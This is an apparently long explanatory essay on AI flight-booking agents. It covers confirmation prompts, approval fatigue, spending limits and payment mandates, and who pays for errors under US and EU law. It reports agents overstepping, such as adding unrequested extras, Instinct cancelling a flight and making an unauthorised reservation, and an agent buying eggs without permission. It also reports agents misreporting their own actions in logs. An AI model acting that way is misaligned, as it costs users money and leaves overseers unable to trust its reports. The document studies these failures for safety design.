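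One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first, let some through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Condition | Questions per person | Overreach blocked | Approved the insurance when asked | Approved the lounge pass when asked |
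|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 18 | 59.6% | 35.3% | 32.4% |
| Automated review | 10 | 53.9% | 50.0% | 38.6% |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 61.3% | 61.3% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted, and then they mostly said yes. Participants had themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran under the rules.

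It isn't clear why. "Allow" rules let through the other 15 actions, but blocking all of those would have raised the rate only to 46%. Some people in the rules group joined later, without random assignment, but the gap was larger without them. Perhaps writing rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so the rules group didn't feel exposed.

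The automated review's failure was more worrying because participants approved 46% of the overreach actions even though they were asked at nearly the right moments. The model sent them all seven overreach actions for approval and did not interrupt them for eight harmless ones.

These results suggest a d of about 0.6 when people approve each action. In the rules group, participants refused only 66 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about, or 33%. Neither figure shows exactly how often people notice overreach, because someone may see that the insurance is an extra and want it anyway. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which few travellers would consider a mistake. Excluding that call, people who approved each action refused 68% of the overreach. Participants had none of their own money at stake, which may have made them less careful.

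For the non-refundable ticket, the break-even error rate rises from 0.8% to 1.1% if d is 0.6, and to 2% if d is 0.33. The first group also refused about 6% of the actions the tasks required, so a confirmation step may lose more good bookings than the 2% assumed earlier.

### Approval fatigue

Yan's participants answered at most 18 questions, but people who work with agents all day answer far more. After enough questions, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

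Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

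Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

A traveller probably does better than 13.6% at catching mistakes. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. A flight confirmation is more like a plan, which is a readable proposal about what the user wants, than like one of many technical commands. Most people also book flights rarely. The 13.6% figure becomes more relevant if the agent asks about every login, pop-up and seat map before asking about the purchase.

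Many users switch off confirmation prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 13 of their 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files. The user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the actions had been approved automatically. Users often have few better options than switching prompts off. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that the only alternative to asking the user was often an AI reviewer that the user had little or no control over.

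*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval isn't evidence that a user wants the agent to stop asking, because it may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to get on with the task.

### Mistakes that look reasonable

People who are fresh and trying to check the work can miss mistakes too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes wrong without visible signs of failure. They were often highly confident when they missed these defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

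Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to shopping in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Twelve employees of a large technology company tried Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve results were wrong. The most common cause was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. This happened to six people, three of whom noticed. Another participant, ordering pizza, read in the agent's log that it had added three items and believed it, but the cart contained two.

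In a second study, people used different summaries to judge an agent's finished work. They recognized 39% of wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to how difficult the tasks were. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed sensible. A traveller could be similarly reassured by an account of how thoroughly the agent had compared 14 fares, even if all the fares were for the wrong date.

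The researchers then combined these lessons in a new interface. The twelve people who tried it found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the wrong result. A study this small could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy. The extra confidence is still worrying, because a confident traveller is less likely to check the booking again in the airline's email while the ticket can still be cancelled.

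### Why payment can be too late to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks that included planning a trip. When the agent finished, people checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went back through the agent's steps to find the first error. They then corrected the agent, which had to redo everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked being able to check only at the end.

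Suppose a booking takes ten steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent picks the wrong Tuesday in the second. If the traveller doesn't see the date until payment, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes three minutes. If the traveller checked the date right after the second step, the agent would have to redo only that step.

Every check also takes time, so Zhou and colleagues built a model to decide where to put them. Let p with a subscript be the chance that the agent gets that step right, and let i be the last step the user has verified. The chance that the first error occurs at step m is

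p₍ᵢ₊₁₎ × … × p₍ₘ₋₁₎ × (1 − pₘ)

For each possible next check, the model adds up the time to confirm, the expected time to diagnose and redo work, based on the chance that the first error is at each step, and the expected time for the rest of the task. It works backwards from the end, where there is always a check, to find the fastest schedule. In the paper's example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the user has verified the first step, the model schedules checks after the second, third and fifth.

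In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking video game. Checks along the way reduced the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. Nearly all of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% longer.

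Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. If an agent gets 98% of simple bookings right, extra checks would rarely find an error, so they make more sense for a family trip with three connections than for a nonstop to Denver. The model also accounts only for time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong flight can incur rescheduling fees, and they suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions. The model also assumes that a user who checks always finds the error, in effect a d of 1, but participants in the first study failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials.

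Payment is also a late moment to ask because the traveller sees only one flight by then. People often notice a preference only when they see an option that conflicts with it. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who didn't mention a preferred brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing a different one. For the Denver trip, the best time to ask about flying in on Monday evening is after the agent has a shortlist but before it fills in any forms. The check at payment is still needed to catch a wrong click or a changed price.

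### Pausing only when it matters

Two research agents are designed to ask less often and at better moments. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) designed one of them, *Morae*, for blind and low-vision people. They first had four such users try an ordinary web agent for a week. Some flight requests named the airports but left out the date, the class, or whether the ticket was return, and the agent left those fields empty or at their default values. In follow-up interviews about cases where the agent hadn't asked, participants had been unaware 95% of the time that there was more than one valid option. A sighted traveller who leaves an agent running in the background may be almost as unaware.

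At each step, Morae generates questions about whether the request is incomplete or several options fit it, then tries to answer them from the request and the web page. If a choice is still open, it gathers the details the user needs, pauses, and presents the options in a short form. Otherwise, it continues.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae, an agent that pauses to let the user make choices, on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. Morae handled 65.6% of the tasks that required a pause correctly, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator. On the tasks that didn't, it did worse than Operator, 44.8% to 55.5%. It made about 70% of the pauses it should have made, and about 40% of the pauses it did make were unnecessary or too early. Ten blind or low-vision users completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, and more of their choices matched their preferences with Morae.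 They also took longer with it, 129 seconds against 87. If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, the extra time costs about 35 cents, which is small compared with the cost of booking a flight for the wrong day. Morae ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model would probably judge better when to pause.

Magentic-UI, the agent from the aquarium study, asks for approval of only some actions. The user first reviews and edits a plan. The software then sorts the agent's actions by whether they can be undone (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). Scrolling never needs approval and uploading a file always does. A click might open a menu or buy a ticket, so a language model decides whether it needs approval. This seems to match what people want. Of the 12 users in Microsoft's study, six thought approval was unnecessary for adding something to a cart, while several wanted it for payments. Some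 also wanted to be able to propose an alternative, rather than only accept or reject an action.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested how much a little help improves the agent's accuracy, using 162 research questions from GAIA and a language model in the role of the user. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about how to solve the task. It asked for help during only 10% of the tasks. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and, in 18% of tasks, supplied the final answer when the agent had none, so the improvement can't all be due to the agent's questions during the task. The experiment supports asking someone who knows something the agent doesn't, but it isn't evidence that people will catch a bad purchase. The people who missed the estimated aquarium price were using this same system.

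### What should a flight confirmation show?

How well people catch mistakes depends heavily on what the confirmation message says. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests would have violated a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four screens.

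| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

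d rises from 0.45 on the first screen to 0.76 on the last, close to the 80% assumed earlier. The overall trend is clear, though the improvement from the third screen to the fourth could be chance. Real travellers would probably do worse, because fewer than half the proposals they see will be wrong.

Hossain and colleagues based the fourth screen on four principles: repeat the user's own words, show the exact action, state its consequence, and let the user check each claim. Applied to the Denver trip, with the traveller typing the request on Thursday, 3 December 2026, they might produce something like this:

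| What the message shows | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Your request: "Get me to Denver for a meeting on Tuesday at 10, under $400" | A plan that has drifted from the request |
| **Tuesday, 8 December**, leaving at 6:00 a.m. and landing at 7:40 a.m. Denver time, 2 hours 20 minutes before your meeting | The wrong Tuesday, or too late an arrival |
| Chicago O'Hare (ORD) to Denver (DEN), nonstop | The wrong airport or a short connection |
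| Passenger: Elizabeth Hale, as on your passport | A nickname or a spouse's saved profile |
| $230 in total, one way, no checked bag | Unwanted extras or a missing bag |
| No refund if you cancel | A mistake that would be expensive to undo |
| Assumed: you mean this coming Tuesday, you prefer to fly that morning, and you don't need a return flight | A misreading or overreach |
| Also available: a refundable nonstop for $290 | A choice the traveller didn't know about |

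Nobody has tested this particular message, but most of it has some support. The weekday matters because "8 December" looks fine to someone who hasn't checked a calendar. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study praised the list of assumptions more than any other feature, and some used it to find errors. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user can undo an action, which for a ticket means showing the refund terms.

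The model can also misreport these details by mistake, which is another reason to have ordinary software fill them in. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, the most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it had done. In one case, its list of actions gave 4 July as the start of a trip, while the calendar on the screen showed 9 July. A confirmation written by that agent would have shown the correct date even though the booking was wrong.

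The last screen's fuller message takes 17 seconds longer than the first screen's, which costs only about 14 cents at $30 an hour. But the fall in legitimate approvals, if it is real, adds almost $3 per booking, assuming each good ticket refused costs the traveller $50. That is more than the better screen saves when the agent is wrong 2% of the time. A "change something" button should reduce the cost of refusals, because a traveller with doubts could ask about the bag without rejecting the flight.

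### Is an imperfect check worth keeping?

The argument for keeping the confirmation question is that a traveller knows things the agent can't look up, such as which Tuesday the meeting is on. Even a mediocre check can be worth the effort. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and a wrong ticket costs $300, a user who catches 60% of mistakes (d = 0.6) prevents an average loss of $3.60 per booking for $2 of effort. A user as inattentive as Anthropic's testers prevents an average loss of only about 80 cents, and would be better off without the question if they have already delegated the purchase.

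The opposing argument is that the confirmation step mainly shifts blame to the traveller. The company decides how often the agent asks and what the message shows, so it strongly influences d. The traveller pays for any mistake they miss, with a record that they clicked "approve". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that the usual summaries of an agent's steps create an "illusion of accountability", and Yan's participants felt in control even when they let most of the overreach through. A company that relied on those feelings could keep a weak check for years without complaints.

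This objection is strong against a bare "Buy ticket to Denver for $230?" that follows 20 other questions, but much weaker against a rare, readable message with the date in bold. A traveller who approves a price on a screen that hides the date behind a link has hardly agreed to the date. Developers could test their own confirmation messages by repeating Anthropic's experiment with flights. They would occasionally show consenting testers a wrong itinerary, never buy it, and count how many people object. Until a company has done that, it has little basis for counting the user's approval as a safeguard.

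## What can stand in for a confirmation, and who pays for errors?

A confirmation does little to protect a traveller who approves the ticket without reading the date. Several other safeguards depend less on the traveller's attention when paying.

| Arrangement | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A spending cap for the trip | Overpriced tickets, extras, a second purchase | A cheap ticket for the wrong day |
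| A list of allowed airlines, airports and fare types | The wrong airport, unknown sellers, non-refundable fares | The wrong date or passenger on an allowed flight |
| Holding the fare, then asking | A fare rise while the traveller decides | Anything the traveller overlooks |
| Buying a ticket with a right to cancel and reporting at once | The cost of mistakes the traveller notices in time | Mistakes the traveller notices too late |
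| A trial period in which the agent only proposes | Mistakes the agent makes often | Rare mistakes, and new ones after an update |

A spending cap should apply to the whole trip. If the Denver traveller allows $400 per purchase, an agent that buys the $230 ticket twice stays within the limit both times. A $400 cap on the trip stops the second ticket but still leaves $170 for extras. Software could lower the cap to $240 once the agent has chosen the $230 fare, which would block even a $12 insurance policy. No cap limits losses outside the price, such as a missed cruise.

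A list of allowed flights can also prevent the most common misreading if the traveller picks the date from a calendar, which takes a few seconds, instead of typing "Tuesday". Ordinary software can then reject a flight on any other day. The agent could still choose a 40-minute connection in Dallas unless the list also sets a minimum connection time.

Holding a fare and buying with a 24-hour right to cancel differ in what happens if the traveller doesn't respond within the day. If the agent only held the fare, the traveller has no ticket and may have to pay, say, $40 more for the same flight. If the agent bought the ticket, the traveller keeps it and loses, say, $300 if the booking is wrong. At those prices, buying is cheaper for people who don't respond as long as the agent gets fewer than about 12% of bookings wrong.

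Paying extra for a refundable fare is usually a poor way to insure against an agent's mistakes. In the Denver example, the refundable nonstop costs $290, which is $60 more than the non-refundable one, and it cuts the loss on a wrong ticket from $300 to about $25. Even if the traveller notices every mistake, the extra $60 is worth paying only if the agent is wrong more than 22% of the time. The refundable fare makes more sense for someone whose meeting might move.

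### A trial period before the agent may buy

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of autonomy. An agent can prepare material without presenting it, suggest something for review, or execute it without further confirmation. In a trial period, a booking agent would only suggest flights for review until it had a long enough record of good proposals.

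The length of the trial depends on the break-even error rate. For a ticket that the traveller can cancel cheaply, that rate is about 10%, and 29 correct proposals in a row would show with 95% confidence that the agent errs less often. Someone who flies once a month would need almost two and a half years to complete the trial. A good agent could fail it, since one that errs on 2% of bookings has only a 56% chance of getting 29 right in a row. For a non-refundable ticket, the trial would take about 360 bookings, more than most people make in a lifetime.

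A trial is therefore more useful to an employer or a developer, who can pool many people's trips. The agent should complete each approved purchase so that the trial also tests payment. A booking should count as correct only after the trip.

An agent that succeeds in the trial should get permission only for similar trips. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models and agent software on simulated tasks lasting several days. How well an agent did the work correlated only weakly (0.34) with how well it kept to the level of autonomy the user preferred. So an agent that proposes excellent flights may still be poor at recognizing when it is allowed to buy one.

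In a separate study with 30 people, trust fell sharply after an agent overstepped once, even though its work was correct, and trust didn't necessarily recover when the agent behaved again. Participants judged scenarios rather than using an agent over time, and the agents were doing unrequested work. Still, the finding favours a long trial over a short one, because a company that grants permission too early may not easily regain the user's trust.

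### Limits that the agent can't override

An agent that skips an approval, like the one that bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, still can't exceed a limit that the payment system enforces. Fortune (2026) describes a similar argument from a team at the start-up T54, which calls the problem a "guarantee gap". Better models make failures less likely, but before users delegate anything expensive, they also want a firm limit on what they could lose.

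One way to limit an agent's spending is Stripe's shared payment token, a temporary substitute for the card details. Andrew Beckmann of Stripe told PhocusWire that the system creates a token when a transaction begins and restricts its amount, how long it lasts and what it can pay for. Each token works only once, like the virtual card that Muse can pay with, though an agent might request a new one.

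Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, also records what the user agreed to. It uses mandates, digital documents with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. Suppose the Denver traveller wants the agent to buy a ticket as soon as the fare drops below $250, even if they are asleep at the time. In Google's original design, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent writes a description of what the traveller wants, and the traveller checks and signs it. This "intent mandate" can list permitted sellers, require that the purchase be refundable and set an expiry date.
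2. The agent watches the fares and presents the mandate to a seller when it finds a suitable flight.
3. The seller prepares a cart with the exact flight and price, and signs it. If the seller doubts that the cart fits the mandate, it can require the traveller to come back and confirm.
4. A "payment mandate" informs the card network and the bank that an agent is buying and that the traveller is absent. The bank can approve the payment, refuse it or ask for more proof.

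If the traveller is present, they sign the cart itself, which amounts to an ordinary confirmation with a permanent record.

Software can easily check the seller, the refund terms and the expiry date. But the mandate describes the purchase in everyday language, so a person or a model still has to judge whether a flight on the 15th satisfies "Tuesday". The agent also writes that description, and if it has misread the request, the traveller has to notice when signing. The mandate therefore moves the confirmation earlier, but the traveller still has to check it carefully. It offers more protection against an agent that exceeds its instructions, because it leaves evidence of what the traveller allowed.

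Jo Lai of Hopper Technology Solutions, which supplies booking technology to other businesses, told PhocusWire that an agent may search and fill a cart, but that many partners want "explicit human authorization" before it books or pays. Hopper lets customers pay through a link or checkout window outside the conversation with the agent, or with stored payment details they have approved in advance. Lai says the emerging view in the industry is that a human must confirm "at some point in the experience", which could include giving permission before the agent has found a flight.

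### What went wrong with Instinct

Instinct, a personal assistant that people use by text message, has reportedly made mistakes that a payment limit would miss. Users can connect it to a credit card, email and a password manager. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collects several complaints, mostly from social media. One user reported asking for a flight's cancellation terms, and Instinct allegedly cancelled the flight before showing what that would cost. A man in Los Angeles said he had to pay $200 after it made a restaurant reservation he hadn't authorized. The booking service Resy temporarily suspended another user's account after Instinct flooded the service with reservation attempts.

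These individual accounts don't show how often Instinct makes such mistakes. The better-documented cases involve email. According to the AI Incident Database's *Instinct* page, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton reported in August 2026 that the assistant had sent a harmless message from her account without checking with her. Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, later said it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions.

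The Denver traveller's $400 limit would have allowed the $200 restaurant charge, and no spending cap would have prevented the flight cancellation, because cancelling a ticket doesn't require a payment. An agent with access to an airline account therefore needs separate permission to cancel or change a booking, and it is safest to give it no access to the account when the user has only asked a question.

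Spear Street isn't known to have promised to cover users' losses. Direct Message News argues that investors are betting that sellers, card networks and users will absorb those losses.

### Who pays under American law?

The traveller usually pays for an agent's mistake unless a company has promised to. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky", but some older rules are fairly clear about who is bound by a purchase.

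Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. An airline can therefore generally hold a traveller to a ticket that their agent bought without showing them.

Section 10 lets an individual get out of a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", a category that includes an ordinary automated checkout, and that program gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have used or benefited from it. A seller can't remove this right in its terms.

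Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's own agent for a flight on the 15th but means the 8th, and the agent buys the ticket immediately. The traveller has a good argument under section 10, because the agent gave no chance to correct the date. The argument would fail if the agent had first shown the date and asked for approval. Sellers therefore have a legal reason to keep the confirmation step even if their agents become very accurate.

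The same section probably won't help a traveller whose independent agent books the wrong date on an airline's website, because the agent made the error rather than the traveller, and the website probably showed a summary before payment. The traveller would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom helps someone whose error the other side had no reason to notice. Federal law also blocks many claims against airlines under state consumer protection laws.

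Disputing the charge with the card company may not work either. American rules limit a credit card holder's liability to $50 for unauthorized use, which they define as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. A traveller who gave the agent a card to buy flights has probably given it authority, even if it then chose badly. The traveller also can't easily complain that the airline failed to deliver, because it supplied the ticket the agent ordered. The traveller has a stronger case if the agent was only supposed to compare prices, like the one that bought Fowler's eggs. Even then, the card company might reply that access to a saved card looked like permission to use it.

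### When the seller's own chatbot is wrong

Companies have more trouble avoiding responsibility for their own chatbots. Tom's Guide's *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible* describes a customer, Moffatt, who asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could book immediately and request a partial refund within 90 days, but the airline's policy allowed no such refund after booking.

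In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* settles less about who pays for AI errors than people often suggest when they cite it. The airline's own chatbot gave Moffatt false information, and he made the booking himself. If his own assistant had misread a correct policy, the airline would not have misled anyone. The ruling doesn't decide whether the assistant's developer would then owe him anything, and it doesn't bind other courts.

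Customers with a similar complaint may still have to fight for their money. Elliott Confidential's *When a chatbot makes a mistake, do you have to pay?* reports that an Expedia customer got back half the price of a $3,519 holiday, although he said the company's chatbot had promised a full refund if he cancelled within 24 hours.

### European rules

Much of the protection in EU law applies at the payment step. A website must let customers correct input errors before they order, and its final button must make clear that pressing it creates an obligation to pay. If the button doesn't, the consumer isn't bound. The button rule applies to flights, although most of the EU's consumer rights directive doesn't cover passenger transport. The directive is written for a consumer who presses the button, and it has no special rule for a consumer's agent.

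Sellers also need express consent for extras. If a website ticks the travel insurance box by default, the traveller can get back what they paid for the insurance. But if the box starts empty and the agent ticks it, the seller has done nothing wrong, and the traveller will have a harder time recovering the money.

Banks in the EU must generally verify the customer's identity for online payments and tie the approval to a specific amount and recipient. Some payments are exempt, including some low-risk ones, but many European travellers will still see a payment request on their phone even if their agent doesn't ask for confirmation. That request would reveal a second purchase or an unfamiliar seller, but not a wrong flight date, because the bank doesn't need to know the date.

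The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, won't compensate a traveller for a useless ticket. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses.

### Promises to pay and refusals to pay

The companies that provide agents usually try to leave the risk with users. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *AI Concierge Services* (2026), which contains the Naples example, explains that consumer terms often disclaim responsibility for information from other companies, make the traveller check the confirmation, and limit the provider's liability to what the user paid for the service. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was higher. For someone with a $20 monthly subscription, the cap is at most $240, which is less than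 the $300 loss in the Denver example, and OpenAI could owe less than the cap. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), users of xAI's Grok Bot, which phones businesses on their behalf, are legally responsible for its calls.

Such terms may not always hold. Morgan Lewis notes that when a company calls its service a mere tool, that doesn't settle whether it acts for the traveller. The service's design and the company's promises can also matter. A disclaimer telling users to verify every detail is less convincing when the company advertises hands-free booking.

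A confirmation step can strengthen the provider's position, because a provider that offers refunds for booking errors may refuse one if the traveller approved an accurate summary without reading it. The firm still recommends asking for explicit confirmation of the destination, dates, number of travellers, price and cancellation terms before non-refundable purchases.

American Express has gone further than most by promising to pay for agents' errors. Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, reports that the company will protect cardholders from erroneous purchases by agents registered with it. Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, expects agents to improve and growing confidence in them to bring more transactions to its network. Gebb also joked that there had probably been as many press releases about agents' purchases as actual purchases. If agents were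 buying so little in April 2026, the promise may have cost the company little at the time.

The value of the promise depends on what counts as erroneous. A $412 ticket bought under a $400 limit is clearly an error, but it is harder to say whether a flight on the 15th is one when the traveller typed only "Tuesday". If American Express pays in both cases, the traveller's loss falls from $300 to the trouble of making a claim, and buying without asking becomes reasonable at a much higher error rate. The total loss stays the same, but American Express now bears it. Because the company can see thousands of purchases by the same agent, it can learn which agents are unreliable far sooner than any traveller could, and it has a financial reason to stop dealing with them.

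### Compared with a human assistant or travel agency

The airline's obligations are much the same whether a human assistant or an AI agent makes the mistake. If an assistant with permission to book flights chooses the wrong date, the ticket is still valid and the airline owes the traveller nothing beyond its usual terms. The two cases differ in whether the traveller can recover the money from someone else.

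A travel agency that agrees to book a trip generally owes its client reasonable care, and many agencies carry insurance against their own mistakes. EU law makes a company that has agreed to book a package holiday liable for errors in the booking, unless the traveller caused them, but this rule doesn't cover a flight sold alone. If an employee makes the mistake, the employer usually pays for it.

A traveller who uses an AI agent may have no comparable claim. Several companies may be involved, and each can blame another. The developer may say the request was ambiguous, and the booking service may say it issued the ticket that was ordered. So an agent that makes no more mistakes than a travel agency can still be a worse deal for the traveller, unless its provider or a card company covers the loss.

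### An airline that refuses agents altogether

On 11 November 2026, United added a ban on AI agents to its contract of carriage, the terms passengers accept when they buy a ticket. Schlappig (2026) reports in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* that passengers may not use them to "make, modify or service a Ticket" or buy anything else from the airline. The ban's definition of an agent includes AI-enabled browsers and applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions", so asking for confirmation doesn't make an agent's booking acceptable. Southern (2026) reports in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* that United can give written permission for an agent.

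United told CBS News that sharing account details with these assistants can expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases or use of frequent-flyer miles. It also said that using an agent to check in could break federal rules, including those requiring travellers to verify that their luggage contains no banned substances.

The security concern is reasonable, given what happened to Instinct's users. But the luggage rule concerns check-in, so it doesn't justify banning ticket purchases, and the ban also covers searching for flights, which can't cause an unintended purchase. Commercial motives better explain why the ban is so broad. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, told CBS News that United doesn't want another powerful intermediary like Google or the online travel agencies, and that searches by agents cost airlines money. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross,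 2026) reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has given a similar reason. Rafat Ali, the founder of the travel news company Skift, argues that personal agents could take over the relationship with customers before a travel company sees the booking.

Other travel companies are trying to sell through agents. Booking Holdings has built its own, and Duffel issues tickets for Muse. United may eventually sell through agents too, on its own terms. Ryanair spent years fighting travel websites that sold its tickets without permission, then began signing agreements with several of them in 2024. United's exception for agents with written permission leaves room for similar deals.

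Until then, a traveller could approve the correct flight and still lose the seat. Cross reports that United has reserved the right to cancel any reservation that breaks the ban. Even with a refund, a replacement bought a few days before the trip may cost much more. Booking through an API may not avoid the problem, because United says it will also restrict agents that reach it through travel agencies and price comparison sites. An agent without permission should leave United out of its search and tell the traveller so. That is a serious omission for the Denver trip, because Chicago and Denver are both United hubs.
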